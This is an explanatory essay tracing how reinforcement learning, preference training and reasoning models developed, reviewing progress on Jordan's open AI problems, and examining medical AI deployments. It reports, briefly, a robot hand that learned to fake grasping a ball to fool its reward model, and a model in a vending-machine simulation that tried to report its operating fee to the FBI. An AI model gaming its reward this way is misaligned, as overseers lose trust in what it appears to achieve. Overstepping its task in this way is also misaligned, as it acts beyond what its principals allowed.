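Suppose a network gives answers A and B a score of 0 each, so each has a probability of 50%. It picks A and gets a reward of 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The slope of log *p* is 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's falls by 0.25. The probability of A is now about 62%.

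The reward can come from any source, such as a game, a person, or a program that checks answers, because the formula doesn't require the reward's derivative. This made it easy to move the method from games to text.

The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the basic method in 1992 as a general way of training networks, not specifically for games. But AlphaGo used it when playing against itself, and researchers developed later versions largely on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI tested one of these versions, PPO, on both in 2017. PPO limits how much each update can change the network's choices.

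Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, note that companies used PPO when they first trained language models on people's preferences. They also compared PPO with GRPO, a later method developed for language models. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the estimate. In more than 1,200 training runs, from simulated movement to mathematics and long computer tasks, PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. This is fairly direct evidence that lessons about these algorithms carry over from simulated movement to text.

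PPO's continued use is weaker evidence. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that researchers still use variants of it after a decade because they don't know how to rank the alternatives. He says that nobody cares about Atari scores for their own sake, and that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an improvement on Atari will help with anything else. If he is right, language model developers may have adopted PPO partly because it was familiar.

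### Learning what people prefer

In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used deep reinforcement learning to train agents on human judgements instead of a programmed reward. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that would predict these choices:

Probability of preferring clip 1 = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

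If the reward model scores two clips 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. The agent then learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do a backflip. Programming a reward for a good backflip would have been difficult.

Atari was useful here because each game has a real score, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use to check whether it had learned what people wanted. McCarthy had hoped chess would play a similar role for AI, as a convenient setting for experiments rather than a competition. The experiments also exposed a weakness when one simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

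Researchers soon replaced the clips with pieces of text. OpenAI used preference training for summaries in 2020 and for following instructions in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. The connection between the Atari and backflip work and chatbots is unusually clear because some of the same people worked on both. The formula for the preferences comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

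### From AlphaZero to reasoning models

AlphaZero practised on games because a computer can determine who has won. A computer can similarly check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is what the program still has to prove, a move is a step in the proof, and the program wins when Lean accepts the proof. The number of possible steps is unlimited, so a language model suggests which ones to try. The program learns from the proofs it finds, much as AlphaZero learned from its games.

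In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants had solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored as many points as a silver medallist. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, kept the checkable reward but mostly dropped the search. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in January 2025. It gave a language model questions in mathematics and programming, checked the results automatically and used GRPO to reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. One version's accuracy on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried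 a tree search like AlphaZero's but could not make it work at scale, partly because text can continue in far more ways than a board game. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language, without Lean.

LeCun describes a looser kind of search that some language models do use, in which the model writes many candidate answers and another network picks the best. He traces the idea of generating and evaluating options to the 1960s, and credits DeepMind's game programs with improving how machines learn to do it. On this evidence, trial and error with a reliable reward carried over from games much better than AlphaZero's specific methods.

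Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so comparing models with similar perplexity gives a rough idea of how much this second stage matters. Lorica reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, as measured by perplexity, in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though it has improved quickly since.

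In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* made a broader estimate for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a margin from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore seems to come from something other than better prediction, including supervised examples, longer thinking and reinforcement learning. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models. It also does not measure how much of the later training researchers owe to games, only how much that training matters.

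### What came from elsewhere

Attention, the most important part of the transformer, came from machine translation. Early neural translators compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal built a network that used the original sentence again for each word it produced, giving every original word a weight and taking the weighted average. In 2017 researchers at Google, who were also working on translation, built the transformer mainly out of attention.

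Translation isn't one of the four fields, but it took something from speech recognition. In 1987 Jelinek's group began translating French into English with the same formula it had used to recognise words, changing only the variable names. A reviewer rejected the first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science." Attention came from the neural translators of 2014, which no longer used that formula, so it drew little on speech recognition.

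LeCun's experience is another reason not to give vision too much credit. He had worked for at least ten years on machines that would learn how the world works by predicting video. He expected prediction to succeed with video and was surprised when it succeeded with text instead.

Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, credits fields that never tried to imitate people. He says that researchers from statistics, control theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) adopted machine learning and brought their experience to it. He sees large language models as fully within this tradition, since they use slopes to adjust the weights of a large predictor. He says their main novelty was the enormous amount of human language they learned from.

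The history supports much of this. Control engineers had backpropagation in the 1960s. The practice of correcting a model after each small random sample of data, rather than after all of it, goes back to the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. But Jordan separates the two traditions too sharply. He credits the phrase "machine learning" to a 1959 paper by the AI researcher Arthur Samuel about a program that learned to play checkers.

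### Without the showcase fields

Other researchers might soon have found the methods that came from vision and games. Independent discoveries are the best evidence on this, and they suggest that the two fields often saved little time. In May 2015, months before the Microsoft team announced its residual networks, a group in Switzerland published highway networks, which also carry a layer's input forward. The group had adapted the idea from a type of network that processes sequences. Policy gradients existed before anyone trained a network on Atari. Someone would probably have tried preference training on text before long, because it is hard to write down a formula for a good answer.

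Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* describes how unpopular statistical language models were when Jelinek joined IBM. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell a grammatical but meaningless sentence such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither had ever occurred. Some statistical models can make this distinction, but his argument persuaded many linguists, and AI researchers preferred logic.

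Funding was also short. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. He thought a machine couldn't take general dictation unless it knew a language as well as a native speaker, and that engineers should wait for the science.

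IBM kept going, and Liberman thinks its way of working mattered more than any single algorithm. The group tested methods on fixed data and scored them automatically, which made each attempt a real experiment. In 1986 the US military research agency DARPA adopted the practice for a new speech programme and had laboratories compete on shared tests. Small improvements then accumulated for decades, and the scores gave officials a reason to keep funding the work. The ImageNet contest worked in the same way. Researchers building general-purpose models inherited this practice too.

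Pierce's interventions come close to a natural experiment on the value of an ambitious goal. While IBM worked on general dictation, most other American companies and universities kept to small vocabularies of separate words or stayed out of the field. The statistical approach flourished at IBM, so an ambitious goal in a showcase field may have saved years. But IBM also had more money, more computers and some exceptional researchers, so the goal may not have made the difference. Text compression, spelling correction and handwriting recognition also needed good predictors, and one of them might have produced the language model later.

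Historians could gather more systematic evidence by listing the methods in a current model and measuring the time between each method's first appearance in a showcase field and its first independent appearance elsewhere. Engineers could retrain the model without a given method, using the same data and computing power, to measure how much it contributes. A long gap for a method that contributes a lot would be strong evidence that the showcase field mattered. Neither test would measure the effect of the money and people that AlexNet and AlphaGo attracted, which may have been larger. The best way to study that effect would be to compare similar laboratories that did and did not gain funding after a famous result, following them over the next decade.

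## The problems called unsolved in 2019, as they stand in 2026

General-purpose models drew on work in speech, vision and games, but Jordan's claim of limited success was mainly about abilities that none of those fields had produced. His essay listed four open problems of classical AI: bringing meaning and reasoning into systems that process language, inferring and representing causes, representing uncertainty in a form that a computer can handle in reasonable time, and formulating and pursuing long-term goals. He gave no test for any of them, so deciding when one is solved is partly a matter of judgement.

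### Meaning and reasoning

A system that uses meaning should change its answer when a small change in wording changes what a sentence means. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, built a test on this idea in 2011. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. By 2019 several language models, after training on similar sentences, got more than 90% of these right. But some of the sentences allowed shortcuts. In "The sports car overtook the bus because it was going so fast", a program can pick the sports car just because "sports car" often appears near "fast".

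Mathematical proof is a harder test because a single false step invalidates a proof, however plausible it sounds. Lean, the language AlphaProof used, lets a computer check every step of a proof, but not whether the coded theorem is the one people had in mind. If someone codes "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" but leaves out "greater than 2", the result is a different statement, which is false. A person still has to read the coded statement, but this is much quicker than checking the proof.

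On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems across mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing effort equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) break down the results in *On mass-produced math*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, all of which specialists had left open, and the published results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and listed solved special cases for another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work was more than a search for a single object that breaks a rule.

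The local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved later that month, is about how sharply waves can focus. If someone drops a hoop flat into a pond, part of the ripple runs inwards, and the water jumps up for an instant when the ripple reaches the centre. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured, in a precise form, that for waves in general, focusing averaged over a stretch of time is always much milder than at the worst moment. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if a needle inside it can point in every direction. People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025. The new proof covers every dimension. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and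 published both.

The same announcement contained a disproof, also checked in Lean, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose a puzzle sets conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, and the task is to determine whether any combination meets them all. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, the time needed for a standard type of such puzzle must grow exponentially with *n*, even with the best algorithm. The disproof doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a running time like 2^√n would contradict the hypothesis and still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. The result counts against Donoho's description of machine learning as recycled intelligence. Most researchers believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers assumed it, so a model that only recycled what people had written would probably have defended it.

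In November OpenAI released two results on linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under limits. A bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cakes, given its flour and oven time. Each limit rules out the plans on one side of a flat boundary, so the possible plans form a polyhedron. If there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner.

The first result is a strongly polynomial algorithm. Earlier algorithms were fast, but their guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data, so a price of 2.0001 could require more steps than a price of 2. The new algorithm's maximum depends only on the number of quantities and limits. The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that any two corners of a polyhedron are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most some fixed power of the number of faces.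 In a cube, which has six faces, opposite corners are three edges apart. But whatever power is chosen, some high-dimensional polyhedra need longer paths. The disproof has been checked in Lean. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, calls these the two big open problems of the field.

So Jordan's claim no longer holds for reasoning whose steps a computer can check. Other kinds of reasoning have improved less clearly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had them score philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this uneven progress, since it needs a reward and nobody has a program that grades philosophical arguments.

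### Inferring causes

Two things can occur together without one causing the other, and a treatment can look worse than an alternative because doctors give it to sicker patients. A 1986 British study of kidney stones is a standard example.

| Successful treatments | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
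| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower one overall, because most of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. We can estimate how each operation would do if every patient had it by weighting its two success rates by the share of each kind of stone (51% small, 49% large). Open surgery would then succeed in 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83% of cases and keyhole surgery in 78%, which reverses their overall ranking.

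Nobody can tell from the numbers alone that stone size is the right thing to adjust for; someone has to know, or assume, what affects what. If the table had been divided by blood pressure after the operation, which the operation might change, the same arithmetic could have given a wrong answer. Jordan describes the difficulty as a "what if" question about patients not in the database, such as what would have happened to a patient who had received the other treatment.

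Language models did well early on at textbook questions about cause and effect. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of quantities, such as a place's altitude and its temperature, and asked which one causes the other. It got 97% right, far more than earlier programs that worked from measurements of the same quantities. But GPT-4 was using what people had written about the quantities, and it had memorised part of the test set.

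In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether models can find an unknown cause from evidence. They adapted an experiment from child psychology in which some objects switch on a machine and the player has to find out which. Models usually identified the right objects when any one of them was enough. They often failed when the machine needed two at once, even when the evidence was just as good. This is a weakness in a model that assists scientists, but it isn't much of a gap between models and people, because adults have a similar bias.

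The study is also old for this field. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra worked out what the keys did in almost every game of ARC-AGI-3 by pressing them and watching, which is causal discovery by experiment. Those games involve no chance, and a player can try a key again. Hospital records are full of chance, patients can't be treated a second time from the same starting point, and the records may omit the factor that matters. Models have made much less visible progress on data like that. Some of the difficulty comes from the data, though, because if the data fit two causal explanations, even a highly intelligent model can't choose between them without more information.

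### Knowing how sure to be

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The same test works for a model that attaches a confidence to each answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence for 50 of them and 60% for the other 50. It gets 40 of the first group right, which is 80%, and 30 of the second, which is 60%. It is ten points too confident on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so its average calibration error is five points.

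Calibration alone isn't enough to help a user spot wrong answers. A model that gets 70% of all questions right and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, because overconfidence raises the loss. If one word comes next 80% of the time and another comes next the other 20%, a model that gives the first word a probability of 80% has an average loss of about 0.72 bits, and a model that gives it 99% has an average loss of about 1.34 bits. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a set of multiple-choice questions were off by less than one percentage point after pretraining, and by about seven points after it was trained to be a helpful assistant.

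The confidence that models state in words has been much worse calibrated on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the answers right with a calibration error of 89 points. GPT-5, in 2025, got 25.3% right with an error of 50 points. The exam exaggerates the problem somewhat, because its creators kept questions that the models of the time had answered wrongly, presumably often with confidence. This probably explains less of GPT-5's error, since GPT-5 did not exist when they chose the questions.

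Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in September 2025 that models guess partly because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. They recommended telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking off three points for a mistake. At 75% confidence the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and below that a guess loses points on average.

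OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models showed that accuracy alone can be misleading. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 was right slightly less often, at 22%, but it declined to answer about half the questions and was wrong on only 26%. Most people would rather ask the second model, though its accuracy is lower. More accurate models didn't reliably decline the questions they would otherwise get wrong. In tests by Artificial Analysis in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more factual questions correctly than its rivals, but when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

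All these models have successors, and training can evidently reduce the problem, but even perfect calibration on quiz questions would cover only part of what Jordan means by uncertainty. He distinguishes between uncertainty from having too small a sample and uncertainty from another person knowing something and having a reason to hide it. For example, a buyer can study a million used cars and still not know why a particular seller wants to get rid of theirs.

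### Pursuing a goal for a long time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work a model can complete. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

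The curve is logistic. In simplified form,

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × *d*))

where *d* is the number of doublings between the horizon and the length of the task, and *b* says how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A long 50% horizon can therefore go with a short horizon at the reliability an employer would want.

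The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By a thousand-hour task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault, rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems.

In early 2026 the figures rose faster than one of METR's forecasters had expected. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model could do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR was using took people eight hours or more (METR 2026). In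 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot.

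The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed the tasks, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth of 2026, which took place in a range where longer tasks are harder for models.

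A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's METR figures are extrapolations from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

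Models can also fail in tests that simulate months of work, even when each step is easy. In February 2025 the company Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price, with a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but every model failed in some runs. Some lost track of orders or treated goods as delivered when they hadn't arrived. In one run Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

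Agents have since become steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a later version of the test, which simulates a year, with about $8,000. That is about an eighth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make. Yet the same model could write software that takes a professional a day or more, since METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours.

In all these tests, someone else chose the goal. METR came closer to testing whether models can form their own when it asked them to design new AI evaluations, a task that consists mostly of deciding what is worth measuring. Its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 do reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. That is a lot of progress for one year, though it is still well short of the work METR's own researchers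 do.

### A person or a culture

Jordan's claim of limited success no longer holds for reasoning that a computer can check or for well-specified software tasks that take many hours. It still holds, though less well each year, for inferring causes from messy records, stating confidence accurately on hard questions, and choosing goals. His judgement that human-imitative AI is very far off was plausible in 2019 but is hard to defend now, because models are measurably improving on the problems that remain.

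He also complained that demonstrations of narrow skills came with few explanatory principles, and he was more right about this than his critics admit. A machine can solve a problem without anyone understanding how it does so. Of the 372 results of 6 October, only ten came with a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its later proofs as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts have to turn into understanding. In an interview for the podcast Thriving on Overload (2025), Jordan said he didn't know whether there is thought in a computer. He thought people could work around a system's errors by brute force for a while, but would eventually have to admit that they hadn't understood thought.

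His main reply, however, is that people are comparing language models with the wrong thing. A fluent model seems like a person, but Jordan thinks comparing it to a culture is equally valid. Anyone who talks to one is indirectly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing it learned from. The model can form abstractions from what those people agree on, which strengthens the illusion of a single mind. Cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions, and they have personalities. He adds that human intelligence is itself partly social. The title of his 2026 podcast interview suggests that he hasn't changed his mind.

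The comparison explains well where the knowledge came from. It explains why GPT-4 could name the cause in 97% of pairs without seeing any data, and perhaps why stated confidence is unreliable, since a collection of many people's opinions has no single degree of belief. But it doesn't account for the evidence about ability. Mathematicians had the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years without proving it in every dimension. Jordan could reply that the model built its proof from ideas that mathematicians had accumulated, which is surely true, but human mathematicians also build their proofs from accumulated ideas.

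If a model can resemble a culture and still do whatever a person can do, the resemblance is not evidence of how far off human-level AI is. It is more relevant to Jordan's narrower target, a machine that seems to be one of us, and to who should get the credit and the money, which is where his economic proposals begin. So he is mostly asking a different question, though a worthwhile one.

The comparison could still yield a testable prediction. People within a culture disagree, so a model that resembles a culture should give conflicting answers when asked the same question in the styles of different groups, while a model that resembles a person should mostly give the same answer. Researchers could measure this across successive models to see whether the training that made them better at mathematics also made them more like one person.

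## Why a system that sees well may still not work in a clinic or on a road

Jordan's claim about relevance needs its own evidence, whether or not he is right about progress. The argument that human skills are not enough for a useful service has four steps.

1. A screening programme or a taxi fleet works only if it reliably helps people under the conditions in which they actually use it.
2. This takes more than skill at the central task. Someone has to know whether the data behind a decision apply to the present case. Many people must be able to use the service without getting in each other's way, it has to cope with rare cases, and someone has to answer for its errors.
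3. A machine can have the skill without any of these other things.
4. So the skill is not sufficient.

A hypothetical eye-screening programme shows how much factors other than the software's accuracy can matter. Suppose 100 people with an eye disease are screened. The camera takes a usable picture of 80 of them, the software recognises the disease in 90% of those pictures, and 60% of the people it refers turn up for treatment, so about 43 people are treated. Software that recognised the disease in every usable picture would raise that number to 48. Keeping the original software but adding a bus service that got 80% of referred patients to their appointments would raise it to about 58.

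### An ultrasound scan

Jordan's own example is a scan from his wife's pregnancy, about fourteen years before he wrote the essay. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus. She said these were markers for Down syndrome and the risk had gone up to 1 in 20. The couple could find out for certain with amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, but roughly 1 in 300 of these tests killed the fetus.

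Jordan traced the figure to a British study from a decade earlier, which had used a machine with a lower resolution than the one that scanned his wife. He concluded that the spots were probably noise that the older machine would not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple decided against the test and had a healthy daughter.

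Jordan gave no error rates for the two machines, so the numbers below are assumed. Suppose 20 of 10,000 fetuses have Down syndrome. The old machine shows spots in 10 of those 20, and in 190 of the other 9,980. Of the 200 fetuses with spots, 10 have the condition, which is 1 in 20. The new machine shows all the same spots, but also meaningless specks in some scans that were clear on the old one.

| | Old machine | New machine, specks in 10% of clear scans | New machine, specks in 50% of clear scans |
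|---|---|---|---|
| Spots, with Down syndrome | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Spots, without Down syndrome | 190 | 1,169 | 5,085 |
| True risk after seeing spots | 1 in 20 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 340 |
| Expected losses if everyone with spots has the test | 0.7 | 3.9 | 17 |

In the last column, the risk that the test kills the fetus is higher than the risk that the fetus has Down syndrome. Parents may not give the two outcomes equal weight, so there is no single risk at which the test becomes a mistake. Ranjit Akolekar and colleagues estimated in 2015 that amniocentesis adds only about a 1 in 900 risk of losing the fetus. At that rate, the fetus in the last column is more likely to have Down syndrome than to be killed by the test. But in both of the new machine's columns, the geneticist would still tell every couple that their risk was 1 in 20.

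The old figure was wrong because the new machine produced clearer pictures. A program that found every white spot would not have helped, because the mistake was to apply one machine's statistics to another machine's pictures. Jordan calls the missing information provenance, the record of where data came from and under what conditions. The scan is a case of distribution shift, which a test of accuracy at finding spots would not reveal.

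This is one family's story, and only the geneticist's remark confirms Jordan's explanation. There is better evidence that hospitals can use a bad risk figure for a long time without noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so no single doctor could see how often the program was wrong. Similarly, the geneticist had noticed the rise in diagnoses but had not connected it with the machine.

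### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's work on diabetic eye disease is a good test of the argument because the program was already very accurate when clinics started using it. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment helps if the damage is found early. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article from April 2020, reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and the result could take ten weeks. Google's program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

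Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the program. Its designers had trained it on high-quality pictures and made it reject poor ones to avoid mistakes. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The program also ran on distant computers, so slow internet connections delayed screening. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

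These problems arose even though the program recognised disease well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports its accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The program caught 91.4% of the patients whose sight was in danger, while retina specialists checking the same pictures caught 84.8%. Both were about equally good at clearing the other patients. The screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so it probably overlapped with the visits by Beede's team. If so, the program was reading pictures at least as well as specialists while nurses were struggling to use it.

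Most of the remedies were organisational. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the rules so that an eye specialist would review a rejected picture alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The program had helped even before this change. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and a researcher called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

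Google has since licensed the program to partners in India and Thailand. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it after it had screened 600,000 patients, using a sample of 4,537 from 45 sites. About 13% of the pictures were still too poor to grade. Among the rest, the program recognised 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients.

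Even so, only about half of the patients it classed as severe really were. As with the ultrasound scan, this was because the condition was rare. Only 146 of the 3,941 patients with usable pictures had severe disease, so a small error rate among the other 3,795 produced about as many false alarms as there were true cases. How much accuracy a service needs depends on what happens after a mistake. Here a false alarm meant a trip to an eye hospital rather than a risk of miscarriage, and the few severe cases that the program underrated still got a referral because it classed them as moderate.

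### Breast screening in Sweden

The most favourable evidence for adding a machine that sees well to an existing service comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. In the trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a program marked anything suspicious in each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

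This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, and Sánchez reviews them together with the earlier ones.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
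| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers that turn up between two screenings tend to be aggressive, so their number is an important measure of what screening misses. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, but this difference could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI led to "Fewer missed cancer cases", as Lund University's headline put it. It did show that AI made things no worse, which is what it was designed to test.

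It is also unclear how much the additional detections help patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. If all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, that drop should have been much closer to 76. Some of them would probably have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treating them did harm. The trial did not measure deaths, so we can't tell from it how many were of each kind.

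Even with these doubts, MASAI is a success for machine vision, and it fits the argument that seeing well is not enough. Sweden already invited women for regular screening, took standardised pictures in proper clinics, and had doctors who examined and treated the women they recalled. The program only had to make up for a shortage of radiologists' time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that a region mainly has to integrate the software into its existing computer systems. The Thai clinics were also short of specialists, but they could not count on the good lighting and fast connections that their program needed.

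### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals do not have enough radiologists. Lund University says Sweden is short of breast specialists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports the same problem in screening programmes generally. But it also found that radiologists who chose to use AI detected 17.6% more cancers than those who did not.

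Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that training programmes in the United States offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists' average pay had risen by 48% in ten years. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

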